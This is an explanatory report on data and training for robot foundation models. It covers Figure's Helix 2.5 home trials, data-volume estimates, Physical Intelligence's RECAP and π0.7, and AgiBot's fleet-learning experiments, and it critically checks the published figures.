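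In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robots with a new model, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026) wrote that the robots were working there "without any new training". Figure had used no training data from those homes, but after pretraining the model on Index alone, it had trained a separate version for each of three chores on data from other places.

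*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the test conditions. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the test out of the chore training, and had an AI model and then people check for overlaps. The robots used the sofas, beds and work surfaces already in each home. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the bed.

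To succeed, a robot had to finish the whole chore:

- **Toys:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold all four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** put two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place and spread the duvet, with a limit of one minute for each pillow and each side.

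A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same design, settings and chore data, but without Index. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the evaluation was blind.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
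| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall result without Index as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. This makes the improvement look slightly smaller than it was.

The comparison is strong evidence that the human videos helped, because chance can't plausibly explain a 48-point gap over so many trials. The exact 56% is less certain because the 140 trials per chore were spread over 30 homes. Each home had only four or five, so one awkward bedroom could cause several failures. Figure chose the homes, and the 极客公园 journalist who covered the test thought they looked like well-lit show homes.

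Figure also says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, so the model's performance did not come simply from heavy training on those chores. But even a share that small can be a lot of video. The app was taking in 30 minutes of video a second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads is about 800 hours. Some of the benefit may have come from training on videos of many people folding towels.

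Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, which had learned the same task from data collected at the test site. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, in homes where Figure had recorded no data.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that rival developers were less impressed. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, said the numbers proved that imitation learning does not generalise, since a robot that generalises should work every time in a new place. But working every time is a test of reliability. The policy without Index did fail to generalise, completing 8% of the chores.

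Zhao's criticism is harder to answer. He wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and Figure's robots failed in 183 of 420 trials. Someone has to watch a robot that fails almost every other time, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, points out that supervising a robot and correcting its failures are part of what a chore costs. Zhao also runs a competitor, and his 99.1% isn't directly comparable, because each of Sunday's trials covered one garment and each of Figure's covered four towels. If failures were independent, 62% for four towels would mean about 89% for each towel:

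```
Figure, per towel:             0.62^(1/4)  ≈  0.89
Sunday, four garments in a row:  0.991⁴    ≈  0.96
```

Sunday is still well ahead on this rough basis. But Sunday had worked on one chore until it reached 99% in the laboratory, while Figure was testing what pretraining adds.

Figure also claims a scaling law. It pretrained four models on nested portions of Index, each twice as large as the last, and kept the model's size and the later training the same. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action, and extrapolating from the first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total improvement. This scaling law describes prediction error, and in the robomimic study the version with the lowest error was far from the best at the task. The home trials compared a policy with Index and one without, so they can't show how much more data it would take to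 raise success from 56% to 99%.

### Ten million hours or a hundred million

Many companies nevertheless plan as though they knew how much data a general robot model needs. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) reports an estimate by the Chinese company Qiangnao Technology that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality data in early 2026 and that a general model needs at least 10 million. Yao estimates that it needs about 100 million. He wanted Maniformer, the data company he chairs, to reach the 10-million-hour level in 2026, and it had passed one million by July.

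The figures don't fit together well. Gasgoo describes the shortfall as more than 99%, which fits the 100-million target, but measured against 10 million, a stock of 500,000 leaves a gap of 95%. The estimate of the world's stock is also hard to reconcile with Generalist's claim to half a million hours of its own by the spring, and Figure's app collected that much raw video in under 12 days. These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as high quality.

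Peng Pai, co-founder of the street-cleaning robot company COWAROBOT, told the 虎嗅网 panel that nobody can verify any of these targets. Many come from past experience or from converting the token counts of language models, he said, and nobody can disprove them either, because no company has collected that much. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.) The figures that Gasgoo reports show how such a conversion works. It equates the 100 trillion tokens used to train leading language models with 10 billion hours of speech, and Yao said that physical AI has one twenty-thousandth as much data:

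```
100 trillion tokens / 10 billion hours  =  10,000 tokens an hour
10 billion hours / 20,000               =  500,000 hours
```

The result exactly matches the estimate of the world's stock, so the two may be the same figure in different forms. Potter puts the training data of GPT-3, the 2020 language model, at about 300 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens an hour, that is 30 million hours, which is between the two targets. This doesn't prove that anybody chose the targets this way.

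The conversion is also arbitrary. If a model takes in one picture a second and turns each into 256 tokens, an hour of video contains about 920,000 tokens. Matching GPT-3's training data would then take only about 330,000 hours, less than Generalist already has. Neither conversion measures how much a robot learns from an hour. For the narrower task of training VLAs to handle objects, Zheng Yujing, whose company coScene builds data infrastructure, estimated that at least 100,000 to a million hours of data are needed.

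Peng prefers to judge data by what robots learn from them. He said that his robots might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road at midday, while a plastic bag at a market junction might reveal that their laser scanner and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. He would stop collecting data for a given use when additional data cost more than they earn, which a company can check in its own accounts.

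The quality of suppliers' recordings is also a problem. Lian said that usually only a third to a half of a skilled worker's 8 to 10 hours of recording is usable, after removing preparation, equipment faults and mistakes. At that rate, 10 million usable hours would take 20 to 30 million hours of recording. Yao, who sells data, agreed that few suppliers can meet the requirements for training, and fewer still can deliver tens of thousands of hours every month. Paying people for each upload also invites cheating. Figure's staff audit samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to get past its automatic filters, and its software discards videos too similar to ones it already has.

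Good training data does not have to be tidy. Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (January 2026) promoted a model that had just come first on a robot benchmark as a challenge to "clean" data collection. Scanford's messy library photographs were also useful.

Those who defend scale say that different kinds of data serve different purposes. Yao describes a pyramid. At the bottom, large amounts of cheap, less precise data teach a model how objects move and the basics of cause and effect. In the middle, teleoperated demonstrations teach particular tasks. At the top, experience from robots at work improves reliability. On this view, it matters less if an hour at the bottom contains little new information. Yao also thinks that tens of thousands of people, or somewhat more than 100,000, could record 10 million hours in a year. Equipment makers are planning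 on a similar scale. Lumos, a Chinese start-up, aimed to put 10,000 backpack recorders based on UMI to work in 2026, according to KrASIA's *This company has built a backpack-style system for robotics data collection*. If each recorded four usable hours a day for 250 days, together they would also produce 10 million hours.

Figure's results are a better argument for scale than any of the targets, because Figure measured the effect of its data. Guo also wants to judge pretraining by its effect, namely whether a robot can do most tasks in a new place without new data, which is much like Luo Jianlan's hundredth-shop test. He also wants to make the curve steeper, so that each hour of data improves the model more.

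A company can collect useful data faster than it can use them. By September Index was receiving about 35 minutes of video a second, which would add up to more than 18 million hours a year before filtering. Figure has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing capacity from Nscale, but that capacity won't start to arrive until the second half of 2027.

Larger models will also strain the computers that run robots. Yao says that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can make 10 to 20 decisions a second on the computers installed near AgiBot's robots, but models with tens of billions would need more processing power, memory and bandwidth. If Generalist is right that only large models keep learning from more data, making full use of the recordings could soon require models too big to control a robot quickly enough.

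## Physical Intelligence and the case for one model on many robots

A company that tailors its training data to one robot has to convert or replace that data whenever the robot changes. Physical Intelligence, the American company behind the π series of VLAs, wants a single model that can run almost any robot. It has pursued this since October 2024, when it trained its first model, π0, on data from many robots. If the plan works, there would be much less reason for co-design, because a developer could buy ordinary hardware, add a general model, and later replace either one.

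### Why the company puts intelligence first

The company's co-founder Karol Hausman gave his reasons in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

His main evidence comes from teleoperation. More than ten years ago, he says, robots could clean a whole house if a person controlled them. The person supplied the intelligence, so the hardware must have been good enough. Even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables. Better hands may let robots do more, but policies still can't control simple grippers as well as a person can. Having a person control Optimus could likewise show whether a failure comes from its hand or its policy.

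The argument is sound but limited. A teleoperated robot that cleans a house has enough joints and a firm enough grip, but it may still be slower than a paid cleaner or need repairs within a month. Figure's forearm and Tesla's fingers had problems of this kind, which a short demonstration would miss.

Hausman's other reason is the history of robot start-ups. They begin with a grand plan, pick a first application, take shortcuts to make it work, and end up as, say, warehouse-picking companies. He wants to make the technology general before choosing what to sell. At the time of the interview, he hadn't decided whether to sell models, complete systems or robots.

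Hausman largely agrees with AgiBot's Luo Jianlan about data. Both expect deployment to become the main source, and Hausman calls the cost of deployment data "basically negative" because the robot earns money while it records. So Physical Intelligence wants a development loop as much as the integrated companies do, but it disagrees that the loop has to run through one robot body.

### How RECAP works

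While working on three tasks, Physical Intelligence found that more demonstrations of the same kind stopped improving performance. Its RECAP method is meant to get past that plateau by learning from the robot's own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and a model with the same name as the paper.

It is hard to work out which action caused a failure. Suppose a robot making espresso picks up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. Several seconds later, the bad grip keeps it from fitting the portafilter into the machine. Training the model to copy the whole recording would teach it the bad grip, and deleting the recording would waste everything the robot did well. RECAP therefore grades every moment of the recording.

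Grading starts with a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure, and the only other measurement is time.

```
reward at each step    =  −1
reward at the end      =   0 if the attempt succeeded, −C if it failed
value V at any moment  =  expected sum of the rewards still to come
```

C is a large penalty. A second model, the value function, learns to predict V from the camera images and the instruction. The value is near zero when the robot is close to finishing and very negative when it is far from finishing or likely to fail. Amin and colleagues rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.

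The next step compares what happened with what the value function expected. The difference is called the advantage:

```
advantage  =  (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)
label      =  "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, otherwise "negative"
```

The robot's arms take 50 steps a second, so this method grades one second at a time. Each second carries a penalty of 50. In an example where the failure penalty C is 10,000 and the threshold is 20, an espresso robot with about 1,800 steps to go and a 2% chance of failing has a value of roughly −1,800 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −2,000.

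| The robot's next second | Value afterwards | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grips the portafilter quickly and well | −1,900 | −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50 | Positive |
| It works at its usual pace | −1,950 | −50 − 1,950 + 2,000 = 0 | Negative |
| It grips at a bad angle, and the risk of failure rises to 5% | −2,300 | −50 − 2,300 + 2,000 = −350 | Negative |

The bad grip gets its negative label immediately, although the attempt fails only later. In the interview, Physical Intelligence researcher Tobi Springenberg said that the real value function sometimes drops 30 or 40 steps before an insertion fails, when he can't yet see the problem himself.

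The threshold is meant to be demanding, so an ordinary second counts as negative. The researchers usually set it so that about 40% of the data from new rollouts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they set it so that only about 10% did, because the demonstrations for that task were reliable but slow.

The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra line of text in its input:

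```
minimise   − log π(action | images, instruction)
           − α · log π(action | label, images, instruction)
```

Both terms are ordinary imitation, rewarding the policy for giving a high probability to the recorded action. In the second term, the policy also receives the label, and α sets how much that term counts. In practice the researchers leave the label out of 30% of examples, which serves the same purpose as α. They also approximate the probability of the arm movements, because this type of model can't calculate it exactly. While the robot is operating, the software always supplies the label "positive".

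Bayes' rule explains why this improves on imitation. Suppose that in some situation 20% of the recorded grasps are fast and 80% are slow, and that 90% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones get a positive label.

```
P(fast | positive)  =  0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1)  ≈  69%
```

A policy that copied the data would grasp quickly 20% of the time. Asking for "positive" actions raises this to 69%, so the robot can become faster than the average of the people who taught it. But the robot can only choose among movements close to ones in the data, so RECAP depends on random variation in the policy's behaviour and on people's corrections for anything new.

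Those corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. The researchers admit that this is a simplification, since experts sometimes choose badly and interrupt the robot's work when they take over.

The full method fits the development loop closely:

```
train a value function V and a policy π on demonstrations from many tasks and robots
D   =  demonstrations of the chosen task
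π₀  =  π trained further on D, with every label positive
for each round k:
    run πₖ₋₁ on the robot, and add its rollouts and any corrections to D
    Vₖ  =  V trained further on D
    πₖ  =  π trained further on D, with labels from Vₖ
```

The first line covers tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Each round starts again from the pre-trained models because this kept the policy from drifting. Scanford's training also restarted this way, and neither procedure has an *Accept* step.

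### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a pair of light arms, each with six joints and a two-finger gripper. One camera sat between the arms and one on each wrist. Each attempt had to finish within a time limit, and people judged it against several quality criteria. The main measure, throughput, is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

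| Task | Time limit | Data from the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 autonomous attempts in each of two rounds | Over 90% success after the first round; throughput up 50% over both |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
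| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput doubled after the second round |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections, in one round | Over 90% success; throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

The doubling and halving are measured against the same pre-trained model after further training on demonstrations of the task, so the gains come from the robot's own attempts and from the corrections. The final policy also beat the pre-trained models without this further training.

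The researchers also tested two established methods on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression, which counts good actions more heavily and largely ignores the rest, succeeded fairly often but folded slowly. PPO was stable only with very small changes to the policy, and it then barely improved. Keeping the bad data and labelling it therefore seems to help. The simple loop that levelled off after 20 rounds had discarded its failures. In the version of the paper that Amin and colleagues published at a 2026 robotics conference, a policy trained without the autonomous attempts also did worse on this task.

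In the box results, throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second, while the success rate rose both times. An *Accept* step based on throughput would have rejected the first candidate. Data from a rejected policy can still be useful, but the second round's data would then have come from an older policy.

In a separate test, RECAP was used to correct a policy's habit of folding an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the 2025 paper, this result came from learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so human corrections may explain part of it.

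The espresso claims conflict too. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), says that learning on the robot more than doubled the success rate, but the paper says it roughly halved failures. The final success rate was just above 90%, so the starting rate would have been below 50% by the announcement's claim and about 80% by the paper's. The paper's more modest claim is safer to rely on.

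The paper also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but according to the announcement it worked from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. In other long runs, the robot folded 50 items of laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance. The counted trials are better evidence of success rates, though even those took place in the setting where the robot had practised. Figure's robot scored much lower on a harder test of generalisation in 30 unfamiliar homes.

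### What people still supplied

RECAP needs people to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, take over to correct the robot when it goes wrong, and reset the scene afterwards. In the espresso task, people made corrections in just over half of the 843 attempts. Only the T-shirt task used no corrections, partly because the robot had become about as fast as its teachers, which made useful corrections hard to give.

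A round could also take 160 robot-hours, or about 53 hours for each of the three robots, if all 960 box attempts ran to the ten-minute limit. Hausman's "basically negative" cost is therefore a forecast that becomes true when the robot's output is worth more than the labelling, supervision and resets.

A small number of corrections can fix a specific fault. Springenberg describes a robot that pressed ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 corrected episodes taught it to press more gently. But he says that learning to press coffee did not make the robot better at folding boxes; for now, only the correction procedure carries over from one task to the next.

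The robot can lift itself off the table by pressing because it is light. A heavy industrial arm could push just as hard without moving, so part of what the policy learned from those corrections was how to work with these particular arms. RECAP also gave each task its own policy, on hardware that the company chose and with data from that hardware. The pre-training draws on many robots, but the RECAP experiments alone provide little evidence about whether the finished skill would work on a different robot.

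### Putting the specialists back into one model

The company designed its next model, π0.7, to remove the need for a separate policy for each task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on demonstrations, videos of people, and attempts by earlier policies, including those produced with RECAP.

Mixing good and bad data usually makes a policy worse, because it learns something like the average. As in RECAP, the researchers addressed this by labelling the data, but in more detail: they gave each recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they prompt it for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. To test this on laundry, they trained on the best 30% of the demonstrations, then the best 50%, then 80%, then all of them. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse data, whereas without them it could decline.

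One π0.7 model roughly matched the separate RECAP policies on T-shirts and shorts, varied laundry, boxes and espresso, and it was faster than them on varied laundry and boxes. So a company that post-trains for each task need not end up with a separate policy for each one. The general model did depend on the separate policies, though. It got worse on all four tasks when the researchers removed the autonomous attempts from its training data, so they still had to run the slow post-training loop for each task first.

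New tasks may need less of this. A person can talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The company then trains a higher-level model to give the instructions, and the robot does the job alone about as well as it did with coaching. Spoken instructions contain no joint angles, so they may be the training data that depends least on the robot's body.

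### Moving skills between robots

The direct test of hardware independence is to train a skill on one robot and try it on another. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 this way on a pair of small, light arms and on the UR5e, a much longer and heavier industrial arm. In each case, the model's training data included no recordings of the task on that robot.

| Task | Robot in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
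|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | Several kinds | Small pair of arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Put a pouch in a backpack; nest plastic containers | Pair of UR5e arms | Small pair of arms | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Put shirts in a paper bag | Small pair of arms | One UR5e arm | π0.7 far ahead of both older models |
| Fold towels and shirts | Small pair of arms | Pair of UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded with both, and folded shirts correctly 80% of the time |

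π0.7 adapted its movements to the UR5e. People using the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the UR5e's larger arms. To put the shirts in the paper bag, the small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open, but the single UR5e arm is tall enough to drop the shirts in from above, as π0.7 did.

For comparison, the researchers had ten of their most experienced operators fold shirts by controlling the UR5e arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never done this task on this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, against 80% for π0.7. Each operator made three attempts, but no number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, while 25 out of 31 would fit. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the comparison shows at most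 that π0.7 is about as good as an expert's first tries.

It also complicates Hausman's argument. On the UR5e, the model did about as well as a human operator, but a fifth of the shirts still went wrong. By his own test, a lack of intelligence alone can't explain those failures. Ai and colleagues say this arm is harder to control and less suited to precise grasps, which points to the hardware. But the operators would probably improve with practice, so the hardware may not be the whole explanation either.

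Even partial transfer is valuable to a company that changes its robots. The hypothetical company with 20 robots lost 7,000 hours of recordings when it fitted a new hand, and needed about 19 weeks to replace them. If half of those hours had stayed useful, it would have needed about ten. Ai and colleagues suggest recording on cheap arms that are easy to control, then moving the skill to industrial arms that are harder to control.

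### How different the robots were

The training data for π0.7 included other tasks on the UR5e, such as the backpack and the plastic containers, so the model had already been trained on the arm's movements and camera images. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the two-armed UR5e as one of the robots with the least training data. The experiment therefore combined a known skill with a known robot. A robot that the model had never controlled would be a stricter test.

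All the robots in these tests also had two-finger grippers, a camera at the front and a camera on each wrist. They differed in size, weight and reach, but the co-design companies argue more about hands and sensors. TARS built a hand with 21 joints, and Figure put cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. A skill learned with two fingers and no sense of touch can't use any of this hardware, and the π0.7 tests don't show how much data a model would need to learn to use it.

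The tasks were forgiving as well. Each fold of the shirt could be up to five inches out of line, although full marks also required a neat final result. The tolerance at BMW's welding fixture was 5 millimetres, and small differences between robots, such as a slightly stretched cable or a camera a few millimetres out of place, matter much more at that scale.

The researchers report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A 60 to 80% success rate is impressive for a robot with no practice, but few customers would accept failure on 20 to 40% of attempts, so a developer would probably still collect data on the new robot.

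The computing hardware matters too. To fold laundry well on ordinary UR5e arms, π0.7 used pictures of the next stage of the job, which a separate model generated at least every four seconds. Generating them took four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, and the policy ran on a fifth.

Physical Intelligence also works on the robots themselves. The RECAP paper of November 2025 credits 11 people with work on robot hardware, and the π0.7 paper, five months later, credits 22. The company needs working arms to collect data and test its models, so its claim about the bottleneck is best understood as a view about what to invent and in which order.

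### Partners, and the distance to their robots

In a February 2026 post, Physical Intelligence presented its models as a ready-made layer for other companies' robots and described work with two partners. Weave Robotics used π0.6 to fold laundry at Sea Breeze Cleaners. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), the robot worked without human control 92% of the time. The other partner, Ultra, packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse.

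AI Engineer, a conference organiser, adds that people step in when Ultra's robots need help, and that these interventions become training data. This is some evidence that a company supplying only the model can learn how robots fail if it has a willing partner. But the figures come from the companies involved, and the 92% autonomy rate doesn't measure how many garments were handled correctly.

Another worry about separating the model from the robot is that if a company trains in one country and collects data in another, its engineers may learn about problems late and correct them slowly. Moving the data probably isn't the main obstacle, since it would add little to the time RECAP took for training and collection. A round of training took about 200 hours on a single H100 on average, or roughly a day on eight, while a round of box attempts could occupy three robots for a working week each.

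Noticing what went wrong is harder from far away. Springenberg recalls a new delivery of cardboard sheets that were badly perforated and stuck together, so the robot began picking up two at once. Somebody standing beside the robot would see this within minutes, but a team in another country would see the success rate fall and have to find the reason in the video. A local technician who can label the fault and record 30 corrections would solve most of the problem, so how much distance matters depends a lot on who is at the site.

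Running the model remotely sets a stricter limit. π0.7 can take up to 127 milliseconds to compute its next movements, and its training covered delays of up to 240 milliseconds on most of the robots. That leaves about 110 milliseconds for images to reach the computer and commands to return. This is easily enough time for a data centre in the same region, but may not be for one across an ocean.

These limits matter more now that outsiders can use the models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets developers upload recordings, train a model further on them and run it from the cloud on their own robots. According to Sacra's profile of the company, developers use the service to adapt a shared model to their robot and task. The "one model" is therefore a shared starting point, and each customer still supplies data from its own robot.

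The service could also settle much of the argument, because it will show how many hours of recordings a new kind of robot needs before it works as well as the robots already in the training data. This measure is equivalent to Luo's proposed test of a data flywheel, which is how much new data the hundredth shop needs. If the number of hours falls from one customer to the next, including for robots with fingers and touch sensors, a developer will have much less reason to build its own robot body.

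## Learning from fleets of up to 96 robots

Robots trained with Physical Intelligence's RECAP method can go days between policy updates. In 2026, three experiments shortened this delay by pooling experience from many robots and updating their policies while they worked.

AgiBot took part in all three. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from January, presents scalable online post-training, a system that AgiBot describes as its own. *Learning While Deploying* followed in May, from AgiBot's Finch group, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Columbia University. In October, Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI introduced Collective Experience Learning in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Infinigence AI built most of the training system.

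Luo Jianlan, AgiBot's chief scientist, co-wrote the January and May papers, and Yao Maoqing co-wrote the October one. Both men promote this kind of loop, and their company makes the robots. The research teams also had to build their own versions of rival methods such as RECAP, so the comparisons with those methods deserve more caution than the before-and-after results.

### Training while the robots work

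SOP runs three processes at the same time:

- **Collecting:** Each robot works with its current policy and uploads a recording whenever an attempt ends.
- **Training:** Computers in the cloud train the policy continuously on a mixture of new recordings and older demonstrations.
- **Updating:** After every 25 training steps, the cloud sends out the latest policy. The robots receive it within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to it between attempts. A switch in the middle of an attempt would mix two policies in one recording.

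Each task gets an equal share of the training, so tasks with many recordings don't dominate it. Within a task, new recordings make up between 20% and 80% of the data, and their share rises when the policy predicts them badly. The researchers keep the model's language component fixed and train only its vision and movement components, which reduces each update to about 780 megabytes.

The system works with different learning methods. Pan and colleagues tried RECAP and HG-DAgger, and HG-DAgger did better. HG-DAgger is a form of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. Ten two-armed AgiBot G1 robots trained one shared policy for three hours, with four robots restocking groceries, three folding laundry and three assembling boxes. The policy then succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials on each kind of work.

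A separate test on groceries suggests that learning on the job is efficient. The researchers started with a model pretrained on half the usual data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are elapsed time, and the researchers seem to have used four robots, so the policy may have learned from up to 12 robot-hours, which is still far less than 80. In its announcement, AgiBot gives the gain from SOP as roughly 30%, higher than the 23 percentage points in the paper.

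AgiBot also reports that when it moved fleets to unfamiliar places, their success rate and speed fell, then recovered after a few hours of online training. Luo's test of a data flywheel is that the hundredth shop needs almost no new data. The fleets only partly met it, because they adapted but still needed hours of practice.

Pan and colleagues varied the fleet size on the grocery tasks. The last column shows the number of robots multiplied by the time they took.

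| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

The researchers' description of the scaling as near-linear is generous. Four robots reached 80% about 2.4 times as fast as one robot, while linear scaling would have made them four times as fast. They also used 65% more robot time. One possible reason is that robots running the same policy at the same time make many of the same mistakes before the next update.

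### Putting a value on rare successes

Human corrections work well when a task is short, but brewing Gongfu tea takes a robot three to five minutes, and an early mistake may not matter until much later. A fleet's recordings also mix demonstrations, failures, corrections and attempts by several versions of the policy. *Learning While Deploying* uses reinforcement learning to train on all of them.

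The robot gets a reward of 1 if an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. A discount makes a distant success worth less than a near one:

```
value of a success n steps away  =  0.9999ⁿ
one minute away   (1,800 steps)  ≈  0.84
four minutes away (7,200 steps)  ≈  0.49
```

The discount therefore rewards speed as well as success. A model called the critic learns to estimate Q, the value of making a particular one-second movement in a particular situation. Another model estimates V, the whole range of values that the recorded movements have in that situation. The critic trains towards this target:

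```
target for Q  =  reward + 0.9999³⁰ × (a chosen quantile of V one second later)
```

The choice of quantile determines how much weight a rare success gets. Suppose the data contain ten movements from the same moment in the tea task, eight with a value of 0.1 and two with a value of 0.9. The average, 0.26, understates how well the robot could do by repeating one of the two good movements, while the 90th percentile is 0.9. Because that value comes from recorded movements, the critic doesn't have to estimate the value of untried ones.

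A rare success may also have been luck. The method therefore lowers the quantile when the model's estimate of V is spread widely:

```
quantile  =  base − 0.3 × uncertainty     (uncertainty runs from 0 to 1)
```

The base is 0.6 while the model learns from stored data and 0.9 once it learns from the working fleet. In the tea example, the method would use a value of about 0.1 in the first stage and 0.9 in the second. The adjustment reduces the risk from lucky successes but can't remove it. Here, the values form two tight clusters, so the measured uncertainty is low.

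The policy then has to make better use of these estimates. It produces each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. The critic can indicate which small change to the finished movement would raise its value, but passing that correction back through every refinement step is slow and unstable. A technique called adjoint matching turns it into a separate correction for each step. The policy aims for this balance:

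```
new policy  ∝  original policy × e^(Q/2)
```

This formula raises the odds of choosing a movement worth 0.9 over one worth 0.1 to about 1.5 times what they were under the original policy. The robot makes such a choice every second, so small shifts add up over a long task. The formula includes the original policy to keep the new one from drifting towards movements that the critic overrates.

The researchers first trained on 652.5 hours of stored recordings. About half were demonstrations, 188 hours came from people deliberately exploring ways to fail, and the rest came from earlier policies. Then 16 two-armed G1 robots, all controlled by one policy, worked for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours. Four of the robots restocked groceries in four different settings. The other 12 worked in groups of three, brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes.

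| Training method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| *Learning While Deploying*, stored data only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| *Learning While Deploying*, with the fleet | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The headline figure of 95% "success" needs care because the long tasks weren't scored as successes or failures. Human judges gave each step of a long task 1 point, or half a point if it was slightly imperfect or needed one retry, and the table shows the average. For a six-step task, a score of 91% means the robot lost about 0.54 points per attempt on average. It could have completed as few as 46% of its attempts, if every loss was a failed step in a different attempt, or all of them, if every loss was a retry or a small flaw. The grocery figures are ordinary success rates,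 but most methods already did well on those tasks.

The improvement on the long tasks is still large, since the judges applied the same rules to every method. The range of values also seems to matter. Replacing V with a single estimate, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score on the long tasks after fleet training from 91% to 78%, but lowered the grocery score by only 2 points.

### Using failures to choose what to practise

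Both earlier experiments relied on people who could take over when a robot went wrong. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid this, because a fleet of 96 robots would need a large team of skilled operators. In Collective Experience Learning, after initial training, the policy copies movements only from the robots' own successful attempts. Failed attempts determine which parts of those successes it practises most.

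1. A robot attempts the task alone, and an operator marks the result as a success or a failure.
2. Successful recordings go into a library that the whole fleet shares.
3. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before it stops. The very last frames may show only the aftermath.
4. The software compares this clip with every successful recording in the library. It looks for a stretch with similar camera images and joint positions in the same order, which may last up to twice as long as the clip.
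5. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second before and after each one, and trains on them more often.

In one phone-packaging failure, the robot kept adjusting the angle of the box's lid until the lid toppled over. The search found successful attempts at placing the lid, so the policy trained more on that step. The policy never copies the failed movement.

The extra practice comes from a priority attached to each one-second movement in the library:

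```
new priority   =  0.88 × old priority + fraction of the movement inside a match
chance of use  =  priority / sum of all priorities
```

Every movement starts with a priority of 0.5. After one failure, a movement wholly inside a match has a priority of 1.44 and one outside every match has 0.44, so the policy trains on the matched movement about 3.3 times as often. If the fleet keeps failing at the same point, the priority of a movement that matches every time climbs towards 8.3. When those failures stop, its priority falls again.

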